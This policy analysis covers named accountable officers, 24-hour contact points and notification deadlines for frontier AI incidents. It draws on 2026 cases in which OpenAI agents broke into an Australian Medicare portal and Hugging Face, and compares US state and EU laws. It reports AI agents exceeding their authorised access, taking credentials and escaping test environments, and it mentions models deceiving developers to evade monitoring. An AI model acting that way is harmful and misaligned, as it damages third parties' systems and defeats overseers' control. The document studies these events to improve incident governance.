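# Named accountable officers and round-the-clock contact duties for frontier AI incidents

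## What accountable officers and 24-hour contacts are for

An accountable officer is a named individual who answers for an organisation's safety duties, whether or not that person is at work when something goes wrong. A 24-hour contact point is a person, desk or telephone number that the authorities can reach at any hour. Rules in several industries, including medicines, nuclear power, aviation, hazardous transport and banking, require one or the other, and some require both. The question now is whether frontier developers should face similar requirements. These are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, though each law defines them differently.

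The question of accountable officers and 24-hour contacts arises because models have begun to cause trouble outside the companies that build them. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the think tank CEPA, lists several "breakouts" of 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic escaped their test environments or hacked other organisations.

Suppose a developer finds at three in the morning that one of its models has broken into a hospital's computers and is still inside. Someone has to decide whether to stop the model, and someone has to tell the hospital and the government, where an official has to take the call and know how to respond. If the government finds out first, perhaps from the hospital, it needs to reach a person at the company who can stop the model. If nobody has settled beforehand who calls whom and who can decide, capable people on both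 sides can lose days.

### Five functions

The accountable officer answers for safety, and mostly for what the company did before an incident, including whether it watched its models, paid for a night shift and rehearsed. Official advice about AI already contains this idea. *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks*, the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance for government bodies, critical infrastructure and large enterprises, recommends as its first immediate step appointing a named executive who is accountable for the risks from both attackers who use AI and the organisation's own use of it. This is a recommendation, and it addresses the users and targets of AI more than its developers.

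Making immediate decisions is a separate job for the duty officer, the person on shift or on call who can, for example, halt a training run, cut a model's internet access or wake the chief executive. The role changes hands with every shift, so one person named in a public filing cannot fill it.

A 24-hour contact point only has to be reachable. It can be the duty officer's own telephone, a switchboard or an outside call centre, and the person who answers doesn't need any authority. Its usefulness depends on how quickly the call reaches someone who has it.

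An alternate is a named substitute who takes over a role when its holder is absent. Accountable officers and duty officers both need one, since people fall ill, take flights and resign. The company has to give the alternate the role's powers as well as its title, and it can easily forget the powers.

The receiving desk is the government office that takes incident notices and passes them on. A company can do everything right and still fail at this step. When an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself) broke into a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare health scheme, the company sent its notice to a public mailbox. Staff check that mailbox once a day, a minister said in Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026).

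Staff on a 24-hour desk must also recognise what kind of incident has been reported to them. A later review by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, concluded that the government had good, well-tested procedures for malicious cyber activity, but that they did not suit novel incidents of this kind. Because it was unclear how new the incident was, its wider implications did not get early attention across government. One remedy is to decide in advance who is responsible. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends that governments assign a lead institution to each class of crisis, and where possible a lead office within it, and that they check which standing contacts with AI companies, vendors and allied regulators would take part in a response. Both steps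 require few resources. The paper cites work by the think tank Chatham House on the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID, in all of which people built the response networks only after the crisis had begun.

In the hospital case, each of these roles would fail without the others. If the company has only an accountable officer, named in a filing with the regulator, she may be on a flight to Singapore when the incident starts. The engineers who can see the model at work have no authority to stop it, so it runs until she lands. If the company has only a duty officer, he stops the model within ten minutes, but he does not know which agency to call, the hospital cannot find a number for him, and six months later no executive accepts responsibility for giving the model internet access. If it has only a contact point, a call-centre worker answers the ministry on the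 second ring but just leaves a message for Monday. If it has only an alternate, he may be a deputy head of safety standing in for a post that has been vacant since spring and never carried the power to stop anything. The government can also staff a receiving desk well and get no calls all night because nobody at the company knows the desk exists.

One person can hold several of these functions, and in a small company probably will. A law can also split them more finely. US government agencies use an alert system called CRITIC to warn top officials, including the President, of threats. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which relies on a 1979 description that may be out of date, any government official could write a CRITIC message, but only the National Security Agency could transmit it. The paper suggests a similar arrangement for reporting dangerous capabilities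 in a government-led AI project, where contractors could also write reports. A private developer could let any engineer draft an alert but have a single desk send it. This would prevent different ministries from receiving different versions, but it would add a step at which the alert could be delayed.

### The notification clock

A notification clock is the legal time limit for telling the authorities, together with the event that starts it. Fischer and Presta report that the limits for AI incidents in US state laws range from 24 hours to 15 days, while the EU's AI Act requires reports "without undue delay". Comparing the limits alone can mislead, because the same number of hours can end on very different days depending on which event starts the clock.

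Suppose the model entered the hospital's system on 1 March. A review of old logs reveals the intrusion on 20 April. Engineers confirm on 10 May that the intruder was the company's model, and the head of security declares an incident on 12 May. A 72-hour limit expires on 4 March if it runs from occurrence, 23 April if from discovery, 13 May if from confirmation and 15 May if from declaration. A 15-day limit that runs from discovery would expire on 5 May, eight days before a 72-hour limit that runs from confirmation, even though 15 days looks far more lenient.

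According to the dates in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI gave notice 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after its security team recorded the incident internally.

Each starting event also changes what a company has reason to do:

- Occurrence puts the pressure on monitoring, since a company that notices late is already in breach. It also punishes the company that looks hard and finds something old, and a regulator who wants old incidents to surface may not want that.
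- Discovery is fairer to the company, but the law then has to settle whose knowledge counts. An automated alert that nobody opened, a contractor's suspicion and a junior engineer's message to a colleague could each be the moment of discovery. A company that seldom checks its logs also discovers little.
- Confirmation leaves the company in control of the date, because the investigation takes place before the clock starts. A slow investigation costs nothing.
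- Declaration gives a clear, recorded moment and allows a very short limit afterwards, since someone has already made the judgement. It works only if the duty officer must declare once certain facts are present, and soon.

### Sharing, reporting and response

A company can report an incident by the deadline before anyone has begun to deal with it, but people often use the same words for reporting an incident and dealing with it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, separates three activities in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

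Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge, such as a newly found way around a model's safeguards. It is mostly voluntary and depends on trust. Incident reporting means formally notifying a designated authority that an event has met set criteria, usually as required by law. Incident response means containing an incident, limiting the harm and recovering from it, often with incomplete facts and little time.

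| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous | After the event, within a set window | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
| Direction | Among many parties | Usually from company to authority | Both ways, or among many parties |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
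| Main actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

A crisis channel between developers and governments serves incident response, so it has to carry calls in both directions. The issue brief says only that the direction "depends on context"; the "both ways" in the table comes from slides the Frontier Model Forum presented two days later at a workshop of NIST, the US standards agency. The practical case for two-way calls is strong. Only the company can halt its own model or search its own logs, and it may not know anything is wrong until an official calls. The government can warn other possible victims whom the company cannot identify. A web form for incident reports cannot replace such a channel, because officials cannot use it to call the company back at night.

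The Frontier Model Forum's own arrangements are for sharing information, and it takes no part in mandatory reporting. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. So far they have piloted it among themselves, and the Forum is still exploring sharing with governments. Legislation has mostly focused on reporting. The Future Society's *AI Security Policy* lists California, New York and the EU as requiring AI incident reports, "but reporting is not response", and it finds no US federal plan for what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. The Forum makes the same point about institutions in general, noting that an office that can receive reports may still lack the staff and procedures to act on them.

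The Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part in a sharing forum can trigger a legal duty to report. The same concern applies to a crisis line, because a duty officer who thinks that an early call amounts to a formal admission will call the lawyers first. The rules therefore need to state what legal weight such a call has. The Forum would also leave many near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) to voluntary channels, so that minor reports do not hide the serious ones. That is reasonable for formal reports but suits a crisis line less well, because during an event nobody may know yet whether it is a near miss.

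The Forum also warns that deadlines which implicitly require a finished root-cause analysis will produce premature and unreliable reports or overburden the people who write them. The Forum's members are the companies that would have to meet the deadlines, so they have an interest in longer ones. Their objection to asking for too much in the first message is sound, but it gives no reason to delay a call that reports only what the company knows so far. OpenAI's experience in Australia supports sharing early findings. In OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised and wrote that it "should have handled our response better", and Fischer and Presta report its admission that it should have passed on preliminary findings instead of waiting for its internal investigation to end. A short first call followed by a full report later would address both the Forum's concern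 about premature reports and the need for early notice.

### Four measures

To draw lessons for AI from industries as different as banking and nuclear power, we need to compare their rules on the same measures, and we use four here.

- Time to reach a person who can decide. This runs from the first attempt at contact to the first conversation with someone who has authority, and it applies to a company calling a government as much as to the reverse. An automatic reply does not stop it, and neither does a call-centre worker.
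- Quality of the first message. The recipient should learn what happened, to whose systems, whether it is still going on, what the sender does not yet know, and which number to ring back.
- Power to act. The person on the line may or may not be able to halt a model, spend money or release technical details without further approval. The official at the other end may have limits too.
- Whether responsibility can be traced afterwards. An inquiry should be able to establish who knew what at which hour, who took each decision, and which executive answered for the arrangements. Punishment is a separate question.

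These measures conflict with each other. Waiting for better facts improves the caller's message but delays it. If the accountable officer is also the night-time contact, responsibility is easy to trace, but the call may reach someone who is asleep and far from the controls. Heavy personal penalties may make executives prepare more carefully but also make them slower to put anything in writing.

Evidence on the four is uneven and seldom causal. Response times are the easiest to find, because telephone logs and e-mail headers record them and regulators can test a number by ringing it. Power to act is harder to observe, since a company's written procedures may not match what a duty officer is willing to do alone. Tracing responsibility generally takes an inquiry or a court case, and those follow failures, so there is little record of cases where a duty officer answered at once and stopped the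 problem. Serious accidents are also rare, and legislators often respond to one with several changes together, such as new equipment standards, more inspections and higher fines, so a later improvement has more than one possible cause. Comparing similar firms with and without a given rule would give stronger evidence, but a safety rule commonly binds a whole industry from the same date.

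## How AI developers reached governments in three cases of 2026

In three cases in 2026, AI developers had something serious to report and had to work out whom to tell. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the government learned of it from an email almost twelve weeks later. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. They had already told the US government. The Australian case is unusually well documented because a minister tabled the emails in parliament.

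### The Medicare statistics portal

OpenAI had asked an experimental, internal-only model how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. It should have answered from published statistics but had trouble finding them. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. According to an OpenAI statement reproduced in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the model ran commands on the portal, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

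Most reports date the break-in to 18 June, but in Australia it was already between four and five in the morning of 19 June. The dates below use Australian Eastern time. Most of them come from Information Age, which reviewed almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled on 23 November. The evidence is weaker for the agency's notice to the Australian Signals Directorate and its first contact with OpenAI, because it comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that relays reporting by the Guardian. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) covers the public announcement.

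| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The agent enters the portal | Information Age |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | Information Age |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a Services Australia mailbox meant for security tip-offs from the public | Information Age |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | The agency's cybersecurity staff find the email in a daily sweep | Information Age |
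| 14 September | Staff start checking whether the flaw is real | Information Age |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw | Information Age |
| 15 September | The agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate | Bot Mutiny |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute | Information Age |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details | Bot Mutiny |
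| 24 September | News outlets carry the prime minister's announcement of the breach | Kobie |

Ninety-five days passed between the break-in and the agency's first contact with OpenAI. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia. The agency took the remaining 12 days to respond.

### Why nobody noticed for eight weeks

OpenAI did not notice the break-in when it happened. It began reviewing billions of old training and evaluation runs only after the Hugging Face incident in July. Its public statement dates the discovery to mid-August, which fits the internal record of 12 August.

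Services Australia didn't notice the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October and agreed that the breach might never have come to light without his company's email. A 2024 audit had called the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents "partly effective" and found it poorly placed to keep services running after a major breach, according to Information Age's *Govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*. The agency agreed to ten recommendations. The audit mainly described weaknesses in handling incidents and recovering from them, so it does not by itself explain why nobody noticed this one.

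No contact rule could have shortened these eight weeks, because neither side knew there was anything to call about. Better monitoring could have.

### Why OpenAI waited, and what it sent

Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the affected organisations. He repeated the company's admission that it should have shared its information sooner (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

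The flaw was still there when Services Australia's staff tested the portal in mid-September, so for at least four weeks OpenAI had known of a way into a government server that the server's owner did not know about. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Tony Burke, Australia's cyber security minister, said in November that AI had cut the time needed to exploit a flaw from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If that figure is roughly right, an attacker who found the same flaw in August would have had plenty of time to use it.

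OpenAI held its message back for weeks to get the facts right, but an important one was still wrong. The email of 10 September said OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. OpenAI's statement of 28 September lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The review may have missed them, or the investigation may not have got that far. A short warning in August, marked as provisional, would have been no less reliable and would have let the agency fix the vulnerability.

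The email had some merits. It told the agency that an OpenAI model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a private account or password. It also described what the model had read and written, and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. OpenAI's choice of address was defensible too, because people who find security flaws commonly write to the system owner at a published address, and Services Australia had set up this mailbox for such messages. But OpenAI's own model had broken into a foreign government's server, which concerned more people than one agency's security team. The email called this a "security vulnerability", which made it look much like the other messages in the mailbox.

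OpenAI also notified the agencies one at a time. Its agents had accessed four government systems in ways it had not authorised, and according to its own statement the mid-August review had identified all four. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, gives the dates on which OpenAI told each one:

- Services Australia and the Victorian Department of Health, 10 September. In the Victorian case, agents had used an exposed access key to download survey totals.
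- The New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, 18 September. A model had used credentials embedded in a public crime map to retrieve system settings and logs.
- The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, 24 September. The agents' attempts to get round its access controls had failed, and what they downloaded appears to have been public anyway.

The notices went out in a defensible order, with the most serious case in the first batch and the least serious last. But the last notice went out six weeks after the review, when the breach was already in the news. A single call to a central office in August could have covered all four.

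OpenAI already had contacts in the Australian government. Emails that DISR (2026), the federal industry department, released under freedom-of-information law include one from OpenAI headed "Confidential briefing". It told an official in advance that the company would open an Australian office, and asked whether the minister would like to comment. In December 2025 the company launched a national programme, OpenAI for Australia (OpenAI, 2025). IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI's head of policy for the country, Brent Thomas, took part in a workshop for public servants. The company therefore had people who knew which officials to write to, but they either did not know about the breach or did not use their contacts to report it. Sending a message through those contacts would have taken minutes, and a policy contact could at least have found out who should receive it.

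OpenAI also had a chance to tell the government at a higher level. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in September and said afterwards that Altman had not mentioned the breach. This account also comes from the Guardian by way of Bot Mutiny. It is unclear from this account whether the meeting came before or after the email, or what Altman knew. He may have known about the breach and chosen not to raise it, or he may not have been told, even though OpenAI's security team had written it down weeks before the meeting. An accountable officer with a duty to keep the chief executive informed would have made it less likely that Altman didn't know, and much harder to excuse his silence if he did.

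### Twelve days to a reply

The email arrived at 2.42 on a Thursday morning in Canberra, which was 9.42 on Wednesday morning at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. It went unread for almost 36 hours. Services Australia has a Cyber Security Operation Centre that works around the clock, and its analysts worked on the case overnight after 14 September. But the mailbox was checked only once a day. In the terms used here, the agency had duty officers but had not connected its public contact point to them.

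Staff found the email on Friday afternoon and began validating the flaw on Monday. The agency's chief information security officer, Garrett McDonald, gave other technology executives an early warning about "a potential vulnerability". This was a sensible response to the message they had received, because a possible flaw in a statistics website can wait until Monday. An intrusion by another company's AI agent is stranger, and someone more senior might have wanted to know about it on Friday.

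The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber agency, learned of the incident on 15 September. The National Cyber Security Coordinator, who brings agencies together in such cases, learned of it roughly four days later. This delay supports the recommendation in PM&C's official review that the technical agencies and the Coordinator share information more closely.

OpenAI offered a briefing on 10 September, but Services Australia did not get in touch until 22 September, which made the simplest step the slowest. One telephone call on 11 September could have established when the agent got in, what it took and whether other agencies were affected. The tabled messages show that government staff were also worried about whether OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. The two sides had not agreed on publicity, which they could easily have settled on the same call.

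The slow response did limited damage because the agent took little of value. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the information from the portal has since become public. A twelve-day delay would have been much more harmful if an intruder had still been inside the system.

### What has changed since

Kobie reports that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, told Altman that the company had taken "way too long" and that its way of notifying the government was unacceptable. PM&C also found the timeliness and method of disclosure inadequate, but called OpenAI's engagement since then constructive.

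OpenAI told the inquiry that it would now notify affected parties immediately and keep them updated. Kwon also spoke of "going through all the right channels", so that several parts of a government hear of an incident. The company is reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025 and has tightened network restrictions and expanded monitoring. It is also setting up a taskforce of outside local experts, who are due to propose better reporting rules before the end of the year. Nobody outside OpenAI can enforce these promises.

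Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that the company had looked for similar access to Australian government systems and found none. He said that if it had found any, it would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". Australia has had no occasion to test that claim. Both companies told the inquiry they would welcome mandatory reporting.

The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November. The one on reporting asks it only to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reports of misaligned behaviour (a model doing what its developers did not intend) and of cyber incidents caused by agents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this creates no duty and sets no start date. Albanese went further on the same day. ABC News reports that he plans a new regulator and legislated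 standards, which would require every frontier AI company operating in Australia to notify the government rapidly of such incidents. The financial penalties are still to be worked out. Information Age expects the legislation in 2027. The law will have to define "rapidly" in hours and specify who receives the notice, since part of the problem in September was that the notice went to the wrong address.

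Another recommendation could discourage early reporting. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the government is to examine options for a "failure to prevent" offence. It is still unclear whether the portal breach broke any existing Australian law. Under such an offence, a company that calls to report that its agent has just broken into a government server would be providing evidence against itself. That may be acceptable, since serious breaches should have consequences, but the drafters should give companies credit for reporting promptly.

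### Hugging Face

The Hugging Face incident led to the Medicare disclosure. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI searched for other organisations they might have affected. By 6 October it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of cybersecurity incidents involving misaligned agents, Information Age reports. The search covered about 50 petabytes of data, used around 7,000 dedicated processors and cost more than $500,000 a day.

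When the victim is a private company, as it was here, the two companies' security teams can fix the vulnerability and clean up without involving any official. A government also has reason to want to be told, since it may know of other victims and has to decide whether the incident is a one-off or the start of a pattern. A break-in on a ministry's server involves the government automatically, but when the victim is a company, someone has to decide to tell the government or a law has to require it.

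According to Stanciuc, Marles said in November that the Medicare case was the first incident of its kind in the world that a company had reported to a government. It is hard to know how much weight to give this remark because it is unclear which kind of incident he meant. If he meant any break-in by an AI agent, his remark would mean that no government had received a report about Hugging Face before Australia got its email in September. The remark does not apply to Hugging Face if he meant only break-ins to a government's own systems.

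By July, OpenAI knew that its agents could break into other organisations' computers during training, but not how many they had entered. It could have sent governments a short warning then, saying that it was checking past runs and that they might want to check their own logs for June. Services Australia might have found the intrusion itself, or at least treated the September email differently. The objection is that a vague warning to every government would send thousands of security staff looking for something that mostly isn't there. A reasonable middle course would be to warn a few national contact points, who could judge what to pass on. This would require those contact points to exist and the developer to have their numbers.

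When a developer has more than 100 organisations to inform, finding the right person at each one is also a large job. Some messages will land in mailboxes like the one at Services Australia. A receiving desk in each country could take the developer's list and use its own contacts to reach the people on it.

### The cryptography findings

In the December case the order was reversed, and the developers told the US government first and the public last. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods, and they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

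Part of the route can be pieced together. On 2 December, three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to move faster to newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, linked that push to the unpublished findings, so the agency must have had them by then. The US briefed Britain, whose cybersecurity agency publicly confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

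The public does not know which US office the companies told first, on what date, or whether they phoned, wrote or asked for a meeting. It also does not know how long either company had the result before passing it on, so the delay cannot be compared with the 29 days in the Australian case. The companies may have used a standing arrangement for such findings, or someone may simply have known whom to call.

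On the evidence so far, the channel worked. Officials were able to warn the operators of sensitive networks before the news was public, and an allied government was able to assess the discovery. But when a government learns of a finding from the US rather than from the developer, the US decides what to pass on and when. Britain is a close intelligence partner of the US, but a country with cooler relations could be equally exposed and hear nothing until the press release.

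### Why December went better than September

OpenAI had a policy head, a national programme and ministerial contacts in Australia, but its security team still wrote to a public mailbox. Such relationships help in an incident only if the people who find the problem can use them, and at OpenAI the people who knew the facts seem to have been in a different department from those with the contacts.

Having a known recipient probably mattered more. Anyone who finds a weakness in widely used cryptography can guess that the National Security Agency will want to know, because protecting the government's most sensitive networks is part of its job. An engineer in San Francisco who finds that an AI agent has been inside an Australian statistics portal has no equally obvious recipient. The website's owner, the Signals Directorate, the Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute all had some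 claim to be told. OpenAI picked the one that security researchers would pick, which may also have been the only one whose address it could find on a public page.

The companies' incentives to report also differed between the two cases. In Australia, OpenAI had to admit that its own model had harmed a foreign government, and a criminal investigation was possible. Those were reasons to let lawyers and investigators finish before disclosing it. The companies had good reason to report the cryptographic findings promptly. They could expect some credit for the discovery, and nobody had yet been harmed. Anthropic and OpenAI were also among those exposed, and both brought forward their own move to the newer standards.

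That makes December a weak test of whether developers will contact governments when doing so could hurt them. OpenAI may also have learned from September, when it promised to notify people sooner, and there are too few cases to tell whether that or the difference in incentives explains what it did in December. Voluntary contact seems most reliable when the news reflects well on the developer, and a legal duty is most useful for incidents like the one in Australia, where the news did not reflect well on the developer.

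## What AI laws and company policies now require

No AI law in California, New York, Illinois or the EU requires a frontier developer to give the authorities the name of an accountable officer, or to keep someone reachable at all hours. New York and Illinois come closest, requiring large developers to file three contacts with the state from 1 January 2027. California requires neither an officer nor a contact, although 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are there, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The EU's Code of Practice has its signatories divide responsibility for risk among their executives, but they can do that by job title rather than by name.

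The three states use the same thresholds. A frontier developer is a company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The table includes the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives that would set national rules.

| Instrument | Must a person be named? | Reachable at all hours? | Notification clock | Who receives the notice | Maximum fine for not reporting |
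|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | No | No | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; any appropriate authority if life is in danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Three contacts, no accountable officer | No | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | An office in the Department of Financial Services; any appropriate authority if life is in danger | $1 million, then $3 million |
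| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Three contacts, no accountable officer | No | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General; any appropriate authority if life is in danger | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Roles, but no named officer | No | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days from learning of the model's involvement | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
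| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Three contacts, no accountable officer | No | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; the police or another law enforcement agency if life is in danger | $1 million per violation per day |

### Three contacts on a form

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement must give the names and contact details of a first, second and third contact. The first is responsible for receiving inquiries from the state's AI office and other government bodies. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has almost the same clause. Developers must renew the statement every two years in New York and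 every year in Illinois, or sooner if the details change. Failing to file, or to correct false information, costs $1,000 a day.

These contacts are not accountable officers, because neither statute gives them authority inside the company or makes them answer for its safety record. A junior lawyer could lawfully fill the post. Nor are they 24-hour contacts, since an ordinary office number satisfies the law. The second and third contacts serve much like alternates when the first is on holiday, but all three may be unreachable overnight.

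Officials outside New York and Illinois may struggle to get the phone numbers. Both states publish a list of registered developers but withhold the contact details, which keeps nuisance callers and impersonators from using them. If another government finds a model inside a hospital's network, it has to ask the New York or Illinois office for the developer's number, and neither law sets a deadline for supplying it.

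Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large ones must register and file contacts. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train one of the world's most capable models without giving either state the name of someone to call. When it released a new model, it would still have to publish a way for the public to contact it, but a web form would be enough.

Both states could fix part of this without new legislation. Each law lets the responsible office decide what else the disclosure statement must contain, so the office could require a phone number that someone answers at night.

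### Who answers for safety

Illinois comes closer to requiring an accountable officer through its audit rules. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including how it designates and empowers the senior staff who carry out its safety framework. The law does not require the company to appoint such staff, but if it had none, or had given them no power, the auditor would have to address that in the report, which the state receives.

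Developers can choose to follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, separates four tasks: overseeing risk management, owning the risks, monitoring how well the owners manage them, and providing assurance, for example through internal audit. Whoever owns the risks also manages the response to serious incidents. The Commission presumes that a company has divided the work properly if, among other things, a board committee has oversight, executives such as the head of research own the risks, and at least one executive who does not run research or product development does the monitoring.

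Signatories to the Code must describe this division of responsibility in the framework they give to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, so the Office can work out which post is responsible for what. The Code does not require a telephone number for these posts. Developers from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative inside it, whom the AI Office can contact instead of the developer. The representative can be another company, and the Act does not set hours when it must be available.

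Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Meta still has to report serious incidents under the Act itself, but the number of days allowed for reporting is specified in the Code, not the Act.

### What starts the clock

California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, according to Counsel Stack's text of the reporting section. New York's 72-hour period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The statute does not say which event governs when they fall on different days, so a developer that wanted more time could argue that the period starts at the determination. Illinois avoids this problem by using reasonable belief alone, which is a good compromise between discovery and confirmation.

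These differences matter less than the definition of a critical safety incident, because no clock starts without one. The three states recognise four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an unsupervised cyberattack.
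- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

In the first three categories, the harm has already happened. This undermines the 24-hour rule, which covers critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Suppose a model has escaped its developer's control and is about to switch off the ventilators in a hospital. Because no one has been injured yet, the loss of control is not a critical safety incident on a plain reading, and the 24-hour rule does not apply. Only the deception category can trigger the rule before anyone is hurt. Other laws may require a warning, and most developers would surely give one, but the AI laws don't clearly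 require it.

California's legislature passed amendments that narrowed some of the incident categories in its AI safety law to cases of actual harm, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The state later decided that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the law's threshold, Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. In November the governor's office proposed wider incident reporting and a state power to order shutdowns in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

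The EU's Code covers more events but allows more time. Each limit for the first report runs from the moment the company learns that its model was involved:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights to another computer;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

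If a model broke into a French hospital's records and hurt nobody, the EU would probably require a report within five days. Illinois would not require a report of the same break-in at a Chicago hospital unless the model had also deceived its developer. If a patient died, Illinois would require a report within 72 hours, or within 24 if others were in danger, while the EU would allow ten days.

### What the first report has to contain

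A report to any of the three states needs little more than the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and "a short and plain statement" describing it. The states' reporting forms must also have a place to say whether the incident arose from the company's internal use of the model. A duty officer could write this in ten minutes, and all three laws allow the company to amend the report later. The EU's Code also allows companies to report in stages, with the root-cause analysis coming after the first report. Updates follow at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and the final report is due within 60 days of its resolution. Under both arrangements, companies can report before they finish investigating, contrary to the industry's fear about short deadlines.

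The state lists omit some details that an official would want at night: whether the incident is still going on, which other organisations it affects, and what number to call for more information. They do require the company to explain why the event meets the legal definition, which is the requirement most likely to make the company send the draft to a lawyer. An engineer who knows only that a model is somewhere it should not be may not be able to give that explanation.

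### Where the notice goes

California takes reports of frontier AI incidents through a web form. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the reporting page of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, offers a secure portal and a QR code but no telephone number or staffed hours. The same office runs the California State Warning Center, which is staffed around the clock, according to a background paper of the California State Senate (2023). The office is also the state's central point for emergency reports of hazardous-material spills, under a separate section of state law published by Counsel Stack. California therefore already has staff available at any hour to take a call about a chemical leak, and they could take AI reports too if the office put the center's number on the AI page and taught them what to ask.

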